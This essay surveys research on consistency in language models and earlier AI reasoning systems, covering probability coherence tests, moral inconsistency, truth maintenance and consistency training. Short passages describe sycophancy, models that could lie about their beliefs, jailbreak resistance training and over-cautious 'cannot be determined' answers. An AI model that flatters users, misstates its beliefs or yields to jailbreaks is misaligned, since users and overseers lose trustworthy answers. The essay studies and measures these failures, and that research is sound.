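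*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) objects that it is unclear how to infer credences from output probabilities, because these apply to tokens, not statements. The Minimal Assent Connection produces a number for each statement, but that number may measure something other than belief. For example, if people mostly ask questions whose answer is yes, a model that has learned this pattern will lean towards "yes" whatever the subject. Rewording a question may also change the number. Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition would fail for a model that could lie.

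Other methods have problems too. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* argues that a model's reports of its confidence are unreliable. It allows that asking the same question many times may reveal credences under certain conditions, but finds no clear mechanism that guarantees this. Economists Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, avoid the issue by treating coherence as a property of a model's responses, whether or not they reflect beliefs. That is the safer way to read all the experiments below.

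### Five things researchers call consistency

Researchers use "consistency" for several measurements. The table shows what we would learn from each if a model's answers expressed its beliefs.

| What the test compares | Example of a failure | Is it a fault in the model's beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to reworded questions | "Yes" to one wording, "no" to another | Yes, if the model takes both wordings to mean the same |
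| Answers to logically related questions | All mammals have hair, whales are mammals, whales have no hair | Yes, the beliefs are inconsistent |
| Probabilities of related events | 0.6 for rain, 0.6 for no rain | Yes, but in its credences |
| Choices between options | Almond over banana, banana over carrot, carrot over almond | No, the fault is in its preferences |
| Repeated runs of one question | "Yes" six times, "no" four times | Not by itself |

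A chatbot can answer the same question differently on repeated runs because it usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. Even if a model's credences were perfectly coherent, a steady credence of 0.6 in a claim could lead it to say "yes" on six runs out of ten, and two of its runs would then disagree 48% of the time. Another model might be stable but inconsistent, because it affirms two contradictory claims on every run.

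Most of these tests put each question in a separate conversation, so the model cannot compare its answers. A model also does not normally learn between conversations, so conflicting answers don't reflect a change of mind. The closest human case is the doctor who never thinks of her two conflicting records together.

### Logically equivalent questions

For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Gu and Chen wrote 350 questions and four variations of each. One question gives two premises, "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" and "It is raining", and asks whether the ground is wet. A variation replaces the first premise with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Others add negations, and some reverse the correct answer.

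Without extended reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. The second figure was 86.6% for the larger GPT-5.4, 86.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 89.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 96.9% for o4-mini, a model built for reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini made the most errors on contrapositives and double negations, and almost none on the passive voice.

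Gu and Chen's "family consistency" score counts how often a model gets all five versions right, so it also measures accuracy. A model that made independent errors on 1.1% of questions would get all five right about 94.6% of the time, so some of the shortfall would appear even if rewording had no effect. A model that gave the same wrong answer to every equivalent version would be consistent but still fail.

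With extended reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose to 85.4%, but GPT-5.4's stayed at 86.6% because two large changes cancelled out. GPT-5.4's score on nested negations rose from 50% to 94%, while its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%. On the "all" and "some" questions, it answered "cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250, always wrongly, and it did so for 24 of the 50 original questions. Much of the drop may therefore come from excessive caution rather than contradictory answers.

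### Probabilities that should add up

Earlier models often broke even simple rules of probability. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models against ten such rules, using questions about future events. A model failed a test if its violation was at least as serious as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation tests on questions from forecasting websites. By contrast, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites a near-perfect result for GPT-5 on the negation rule.

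More recent tests use harder combinations. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked, in separate sessions, how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. They measured incoherence by the profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against the answers. One model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to a range covering exactly those two. The first two add up to only 0.7833, so someone betting on the difference could lock in about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

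The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar also asked about two stocks together, or about several days. Irrelevant details in the question could increase its incoherence tenfold. Useful information, such as a real news headline about the company, also made its answers less coherent.

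In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models, including some of the newest, on a rule that requires them to reason about something hidden. In one problem, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and each source is either careful or careless. The correct probability that one of them, the Gazette, is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of these numbers separately and compared each model's direct answer for the overall probability with the one its other answers implied.

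The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had the largest average gap, equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from lasting incoherence. Averaging several answers will remove most of a gap that is +5 points in one wording and −5 in another, but it won't help if the gap is about +5 in every wording. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps overall, but GLM's mostly varied with the wording, while more of Gemini's persisted. These estimates are rough because they come from only 57 problems.

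*OptimismBench* (2026) found that three models from Anthropic and Google almost never rated "A and B" more likely than A alone. But when given progressively stronger evidence for or against something, the models moved their probabilities the wrong way in roughly 30% to 47% of cases. This second mistake is closer to what philosophers call substantive irrationality, because the laws of probability alone don't determine what counts as stronger evidence, and a model could make the mistake while keeping its probabilities coherent.

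### Preferences and repeated attempts

*Utility Engineering* (2025) elicits preferences from language models, computes utilities from them and argues that the models have coherent value systems of their own, beyond biases copied from their training text. Orderly choices alone would not establish this, because a model that always chose whichever option came first in the alphabet would have complete and transitive preferences that few people would call values. Nor would orderly preferences show that a model's beliefs were consistent, since someone can rank all their options and still hold contradictory beliefs.

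*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines variation between repeated attempts at the same task. It divides a model's error into bias, how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance, how much the answers scatter around that average. It defines "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance. The table shows this calculation for a single yes-or-no question, with right answers scored as 1, wrong answers scored as 0, and distances squared.

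| Runs with the right answer | Total error | Error from variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.21 | 70% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 99% |

In this simple case, the measure equals the share of right answers. The model that is always wrong scores as perfectly coherent, and the one that is nearly always right scores as almost entirely incoherent. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, made the same complaint about a broken model that always gives one answer. In the comments, the researchers agreed that "coherence" had confused people and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

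Their main finding does not depend on that word. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times per question. The longer the models reasoned, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this pattern, and *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the conclusion open. But Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but variance made up more of their error. As the Qwen3 models got larger, they became less variable on easy questions, while on the hardest ones variance made up a constant or growing share of their error.

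Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail unpredictably, as in an industrial accident, than to steadily pursue a wrong goal. That inference goes well beyond the evidence from these tasks. The experiments also provide little evidence about inconsistent beliefs, since a model that is unsure of an answer can give different answers on different runs without contradicting itself. Potash, who measured whether probabilities were consistent with one another, found no sign that longer reasoning on a given question made them more or less consistent.

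### Does consistency go with accuracy?

Models with more coherent answers tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across their 15 models, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order. However, the differences in accuracy were small, with average Brier penalties ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216, even though the least coherent model was about a hundred times as exploitable as the most coherent one.

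Potash also found that, within a single model, answers with large gaps had two to five times the error of answers with small ones. Part of this is arithmetic, because when two ways of reaching a number disagree, at least one must be wrong, though the gap doesn't show which. When the gap was large, the number implied by Gemini's other answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time, compared with 28% for Haiku.

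Instability is also a useful warning sign. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) asked models the same questions in three ways and found that agreement among the answers was a good sign that they were correct. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that four models were more often right on tasks where they took similar steps each time. Task difficulty may explain part of this, since easy tasks produce both correct answers and similar steps. Among tasks of medium difficulty, the advantage ranged from 7 to 34 percentage points, but this is based on only 32 tasks.

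Making a model more consistent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its probabilities to make them consistent. The model then passed more tests of the rule they had corrected for, but its forecasts did not reliably improve. This is compatible with the result that moving towards the nearest coherent credences always improves accuracy, because that result concerns the total penalty for all the credences involved. Moving both of Nora's credences from 0.6 to 0.5, for example, lowered her total penalty but took her forecast of rain further from the real chance of 60%. The corrected forecaster returned only the answer to the original question, and that answer could become less accurate in the same way.

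A model can also be coherent without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything would pass three of their ten tests. *Beyond Calibration* gives a similar example in which a system passes every test on questions with three possible answers by always giving each answer a probability of 1/3 and its negation 2/3. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent but who will almost certainly be wrong, because she is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

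### Choosing answers that fit together

Some researchers use consistency to choose answers when nobody has marked the correct ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) describes one such method, internal coherence maximization. Suppose a company wants a model to judge which of two essays is better argued but has no human judgements to train it on. A version of the method for large datasets works as follows.

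1. The model labels every pair of essays, and a program changes labels that contradict one another, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.
2. The program divides the pairs into several groups, keeping logically connected pairs together.
3. For each group, it trains the model on the labels of all the other groups, has the model label this group again, and repairs any new contradictions.
4. It combines the new labels, trains the model on them and repeats the process.

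Each round favours labels that the model can predict from the rest, so the labels gradually come to follow a common pattern. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this and similar methods have matched the results of training on correct labels.

However, false labels can also follow a common pattern. If the model always rated the longer essay higher, its labels would never contradict one another, and each would be easy to predict from the rest. They could fit together better than the correct labels, since good arguments are harder to recognise than long ones. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* shows that such methods succeed when the model's original training has already given it a good approximation to the truth about the task, so that the method brings out knowledge the model already has. If the model had instead learned to associate length with quality,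 more rounds could strengthen the mistake, and someone would have to read some of the essays to discover it.

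## What consistency should designers ask of an advanced AI system?

The company with the essays can train its model towards consistent labels without deciding how much consistency it needs. Designers of earlier AI systems had to make that decision, because they stored beliefs as written statements and wrote the rules of inference themselves. They had to specify what the program would do when two statements conflicted.

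In 1974 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, denied that consistency was "necessary or even desirable" in a developing intelligent system. He was arguing against using formal logic to represent common sense. One of his complaints was that in classical logic a new premise can add conclusions but never remove any, whereas people often drop conclusions when they learn something new. He thought the important thing was how a mind handles conflicts and learns from its mistakes.

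Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system let programs drop conclusions while still aiming for consistency. It stored the reasons for each belief, including assumptions the program made only because it had no evidence against them. Suppose a delivery planner assumes that its van is free and that a bridge is open, and infers that a parcel will arrive by noon. The driver then reports that it won't. The system traces the failed prediction back to the two assumptions, withdraws one of them along with everything that depended on it, and records that the two cannot both be true. The planner's beliefs now have no known inconsistency, but the system may have withdrawn the wrong assumption.

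### A reasoner that knows it makes mistakes

The planner was using default reasoning, drawing a conclusion because nothing it knew ruled it out. The computer scientist Donald Perlis argued in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning* that any program that reasons this way, remembers its conclusions and knows that it makes mistakes will form inconsistent beliefs. In his example, a program knows that Tweety is a bird and tentatively concludes that Tweety can fly. It then adopts that conclusion without qualification, and has to correct itself when it learns that Tweety is an ostrich.

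A designer might try to avoid the jump by storing only "Tweety can probably fly". Perlis answers by defining a belief as something an agent is willing to use as a step in planning. A man may think his car is very likely where he parked it. If he checks the bus times in case it isn't, he believes only that the car is likely to be there. If he makes no other arrangements, he believes that it is there, even though he would admit he isn't certain. On this definition, any program that makes plans will have many beliefs.

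Now suppose the program works in a zoo and has concluded of 1,000 birds that each can fly.

1. It can list these conclusions, and it still believes every one of them.
2. It knows that default reasoning sometimes goes wrong, so it also believes that at least one conclusion on the list is false.
3. These 1,001 beliefs cannot all be true.

As Perlis notes, this is the same case as the historian's preface, and the proof depends on the list. David Israel suggested in 1980 that a reasoner contradicts itself by admitting that some of its beliefs are false. Perlis replies that this doesn't follow, because the admission doesn't identify the beliefs. To derive a contradiction, the reasoner would need a complete list of its beliefs and would also have to believe that the list was complete. The zoo's records avoid this difficulty because they contain a definite list of conclusions.

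The historian could keep her beliefs and avoid an explicit contradiction by not combining them all into a single claim. Perlis's idealised reasoner uses all of classical logic, so it combines its beliefs and derives an explicit contradiction. A designer could prevent this by giving the program no memory of its conclusions or no belief that it makes mistakes, but either change would make it worse at correcting itself. It is better to restrict what the program may infer.

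Perlis thinks contradictions can be harmful, and he observes that people rarely tolerate a direct contradiction within a single plan. If someone plans to drop a cup by letting go, but then sees honey on the rim that will stick it to her fingers, she has to notice that "it will fall" and "it won't fall" conflict before she can think of a better plan.

### Active logic

Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2008), in *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*, describe a logic for such reasoners that Perlis helped to develop. A program using active logic reasons in steps and keeps track of the time. At each step it copies forward most of what it believed at the step before and adds new conclusions. Three rules deal with direct contradictions:

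- If the database contains both p and not-p, the program adds a note saying so at the next step.
- It copies neither statement forward.
- It doesn't use either of them as a premise.

The doctor's file shows the effect.

| Step | Contents of the database |
|---|---|
| 1 | The patient is allergic. The patient is not allergic. If he is allergic, he needs a wristband. He is diabetic. If he is diabetic, he needs a special diet. |
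| 2 | Step 1 contained a contradiction about the allergy. If he is allergic, he needs a wristband. He is diabetic. If he is diabetic, he needs a special diet. He needs a special diet. |

The program keeps reasoning about diabetes and draws no conclusion about the wristband. The note can prompt it to look for the cause of the conflict, and it may later reinstate one of the two statements. In Doyle's system a separate process resolves contradictions, while in active logic the program resolves them as part of its ordinary reasoning.

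The method takes little computation because the program looks only for direct contradictions. Before adding p to its database, it searches for not-p, but it doesn't check whether p is consistent with everything else there. The database can therefore contain three beliefs like the cook's until the program happens to derive the contradiction. Anderson and colleagues accept this because they think contradictions are inevitable and nobody can check a large database completely.

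However, detecting a contradiction is not enough to resolve it sensibly. Suppose the program stores a record that the patient isn't allergic to penicillin, along with the statements that he once had a rash after taking it and that anyone who had such a rash is allergic. It infers that he is allergic and detects the conflict. It then drops the record and immediately infers the allergy again from the two statements about the rash, which it still has. With only the basic rules, a conclusion that the program can derive again will override a direct report, even one from a reliable test. A designer needs further rules that make the program re-examine its premises as well.

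An earlier version of active logic had a worse fault. Johan Hovold showed that a program using it could reach any conclusion in two steps without ever stopping at a direct contradiction. From "he is not allergic" it could infer "if he is allergic, the pharmacy is on fire", which is valid in classical logic because the "if" part is false. At the next step it could infer the allergy from the rash, and the fire from the allergy. Anderson and colleagues changed the theory to block this, and also suggest leaving out the rule behind the first inference. They leave open which sets of rules let a program infer as much as possible without the same problem.

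Perlis, in *Consistency at the Core of Commonsense*, later proposed that a program needs only a small set of general strategies for handling surprises, such as trying again, asking for help and giving up. For example, a player who drops some of her checkers down a storm drain during an outdoor tournament does better to ask the referees what to do than to spend the afternoon working out how to get them back. On this view, a contradiction is a clue that something needs attention. Perlis expects the set of strategies to be consistent even if the rest of the database isn't, just as the hospital's managers needed to be consistent about the results of their own policy. He reports that small systems of this kind have worked in several areas, but says it is only his opinion that they would also work with much larger databases.

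### Goertzel's shared store

Unlike Perlis, who starts from a single body of beliefs, Goertzel starts from several. He thinks an advanced system must be able to revise its axioms as it learns, and that different parts of it will need different axioms. One part might learn to write programs, while others learn to interpret language, find patterns in what the system sees, or reason about changes to the system itself. Keeping all of them strictly consistent while each is still developing would take a great deal of effort and slow them down.

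Goertzel considers two other designs. One uses a master logic that contains all the others, but finding it may be impossible or take far too much computation. The other seals each part off and lets a controller choose among them, but then the parts could not share knowledge. He therefore proposes a common store through which the parts exchange knowledge. The parts may be inconsistent with one another, but there are limits on how far an inconsistency can spread. In his own design, OpenCog Hyperon, this store is called the Atomspace. The proposal resembles chunk and permeate and faces the same difficulty, since the results depend on what information the designers allow to pass between the parts.

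Goertzel suggests giving each statement in the store two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the evidence in its favour and one for the evidence against it.

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | true |
| (0, 1) | false |
| (0, 0) | neither |
| (1, 1) | both |
| (0.7, 0.8) | true to degree 0.7 and false to degree 0.8 |

A single number would lose some of this information. If we turned each pair into one number by dividing the evidence in favour by the total, (0.7, 0.8) would become about 0.47, and so would (0.07, 0.08). The first pair describes a question with a lot of evidence on both sides, and the second describes one that hardly anybody has looked into. A system that could tell them apart could choose between finding out why its sources disagree and looking for more sources.

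At some point the system has to act, and one of Goertzel's rules simplifies the evidence by discarding the weaker side. Given ten observations for a statement and six against, it keeps the ten and ignores the six. This saves effort but can make the system unstable. If the count changed from ten for and nine against to nine for and ten against, the rule would discard the supporting observations instead of the opposing ones, so a couple of observations could completely reverse the system's opinion. Goertzel also describes gentler versions that reduce the weaker side without removing it.

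Goertzel (2021) takes the four basic values in *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation* from a logic by Anna Patterson. He shows how averaging them over many possible situations yields the values that OpenCog's probabilistic reasoning engine already uses. This mathematical link between two ways of representing evidence gives designers some reason to think that the paired values can work alongside probabilities. It cannot show that a system with such a store would learn faster or make better decisions than one that kept its knowledge consistent. Someone would have to build both systems and compare them to show that. Goertzel acknowledges this in his essay on the store, whose subtitle includes the phrase "wild speculations".

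The paired values are also less inconsistent than they seem. There can be strong evidence that the bridge is open and strong evidence that it is closed, so a system that records (0.7, 0.8) need not believe a contradiction about the bridge. Under Perlis's definition, it would believe a contradiction only if it were willing to plan one delivery assuming the bridge was open and another for the same hour assuming it was closed.

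### Reasonable moral inconsistency

Evidence can eventually settle whether a bridge is open, but people who agree on all the facts still disagree about moral questions. In *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, a 2026 conference paper, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues reject a general requirement that a chatbot take the same moral position each time. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency of each kind is sometimes justified and even desirable. They propose treating consistency as a defeasible norm, which a model should normally follow but may depart from for a recognisable moral or contextual reason if it makes that reason clear. They also think that recent tests of moral consistency may do harm by treating it as always good.

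For example, suppose a chatbot tells one woman that she should be honest with her sister about a failed exam, but tells another that she can wait before being honest with hers. When asked why, it explains that the second sister is having an operation tomorrow. A strict defender of consistency would say that the chatbot has still been consistent, because the operation makes the two cases different. If every good reason for an exception marks a difference between cases, a model that makes only justified exceptions is following a consistent but more detailed principle.

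That may well be right, but designers can't write out the detailed principle in advance. A benchmark that scored the two answers as a contradiction would push the model towards a cruder rule. Stenseke and colleagues require the chatbot to give its reason, so that other people can check whether it would treat a third sister the same way. This makes their norm more demanding than a heuristic, which a person can drop without having to explain why.

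*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) warns that a language model may offer plausible ethical justifications without being able to keep to one set of principles. For the paper, researchers gave moral scenarios to several models, including versions of GPT, Mistral and Llama, and converted the answers into logical statements to look for conflicts. They found significant inconsistency even when a model was supposed to be applying a single school of moral thought. Moral disagreement can't excuse this, because if a model is asked to apply utilitarianism to two equivalent cases and reaches opposite verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong by utilitarian standards.

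### Reasons to ask for more

One reason to demand consistency is that people need to predict what a system will do. Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements* describes a study in which researchers gave chatbots dilemmas that a self-driving car might face, such as whether to hit pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill the passengers. Labelling the options with letters instead of numbers could change a chatbot's choice. Testers could approve such a system after giving it a thousand dilemmas with numbered options and still know little about what it will do when someone uses letters. The difference is also a fault under Stenseke and colleagues' norm, because no moral reason could justify it.

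Fairness gives a further reason. If two people in the same circumstances ask a benefits office's chatbot whether they can claim, the answer shouldn't depend on which of them writes more formally. (A chatbot that wrongly refused everyone would also treat like cases alike, so this is only part of being fair.)

*SaGE* (2024) argues that consistency becomes crucial for reliability when a moral question has no agreed answer, and proposes a way to measure it. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) takes a similar approach to real public debates. Because people don't share one set of values to compare a model's beliefs with, it tests whether the beliefs the model expresses are consistent. Both are useful for finding models whose positions shift, but neither shows that a model's position is a good one, because bigoted views can also be consistent.

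Contradictions may reveal errors more reliably on factual questions than on questions of value. Queloz (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks truths are all connected while lies are "kind of disconnected". If so, a model trained on partly false text could find many of the falsehoods because they don't fit with the rest of what it learned. Queloz asks whether the same would work for questions of value. If a city has to choose between preserving a historic street and building homes for people who need them, both considerations may be genuine even though no decision can fully satisfy both. A model that treated this tension as a sign of error might discard one of the considerations to make its values fit together.

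### Training for consistency

Researchers have begun to train models directly for consistency. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies this training to two common failures. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt whatever the user seems to believe, and a jailbreak is a way of wording a harmful request so that the model no longer refuses it. The basic method has three steps.

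1. Ask the model a plain question and save its answer.
2. Add something that should make no difference, such as a hint that the user favours option B, or the text of a known jailbreak.
3. Train the model to give the saved answer to the altered question.

Irpan and colleagues compared this method, which other researchers had developed, with a new one. The new method trains the model to compute the same internal activations (the numbers it produces while processing a question) for both versions. The two methods reduced sycophancy equally well, but the older one, which trains on the answers, prevented more jailbreaks. Training on an old collection of answers can make a newer model less capable or teach it guidelines that its developers have since replaced. Both methods avoid this by using answers from the model itself.

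*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compares four such methods on five models. It measures sycophancy by how much more often a model chooses an answer after a hint suggesting it than without one. A model that chose option B 10% of the time without a hint and 40% of the time after a hint suggesting B would score 0.30. The comparison also includes a broad exam of general knowledge, because training a model to ignore hints could also reduce what it knows about other subjects.

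That kind of exam won't catch every side effect. The training makes the model keep its first answer whether or not that answer is right, and a user's opinion is sometimes good evidence. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about drug interactions correctly, and a pharmacist who uses it is right 95% of the time. If the model adopted her opinion, it would be right more often. But she would then learn nothing from asking it, whereas a model that ignored her opinion could still catch some of her mistakes. Designers have to decide whether the model is meant to be right as often as possible or to check her answers independently before they can say that her opinion "should make no difference".

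In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026), Pres, Li and colleagues propose a general version of this approach. They argue that developers are wrong to judge each answer separately, and that many existing techniques already work by requiring certain answers to agree. They would extend the method to a model's descriptions of itself, so that they match its behavior. However, training could correct a mismatch by changing either the behavior or the description. If a model says that it never flatters people but does, training could stop the flattery or teach the model to admit to it, so the designers would have to specify which they wanted.

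Itamar Pres also co-wrote the paper defending reasonable inconsistency. The two proposals are compatible as long as designers choose carefully which answers must agree. They can train a model to ignore the difference between letters and numbers without training it to ignore a sister's operation.

### Beliefs, answers, values and conduct

Suppose a hospital installs an AI system to manage its pharmacy. Its designers can ask for different things in different parts of the system.

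Designers can reasonably require an advanced AI system to detect direct contradictions, stop using either claim, and record the conflict for somebody to investigate. They shouldn't require all its stored beliefs to be consistent. The system can't check them all, and if it stores a million records as beliefs, along with the belief that some of them are wrong, its beliefs will be inconsistent however carefully it works.

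An advanced AI system's answers need to be more consistent than its beliefs. If the system tells a nurse that a patient has an allergy and tells a doctor that the patient doesn't, neither will know there is a problem, because they can't see the database. The system can avoid this even while its records conflict, by telling both of them that one clinic reported an allergy and another reported none. The arguments from prediction and from rewording apply fully to the system's answers, but they still allow it to change an answer when it learns something new.

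The case for strict consistency is weakest for the system's *values*. A system that always put low costs above everything else would have consistent preferences, but patients would be better off with one for which some choices between cost and comfort were hard to settle. Designers who are unsure that they have given a system the right values have little reason to make it pursue those values more single-mindedly. The norm proposed by Stenseke and colleagues suits this area best because it allows exceptions but requires reasons that people can examine.

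*Conduct* needs the strictest standard, at least within a single plan. If one copy of the system orders a drug while another cancels the order, the patient goes without it. Some limits, such as a ban on releasing opioids without a pharmacist's approval, should also hold no matter how someone words a request. A rule that allowed exceptions for good reasons would be dangerous here, because anyone with a moving enough reason might talk the system into one. The system can follow the ban even if its records are full of contradictions, because it only has to establish whether the pharmacist has approved.
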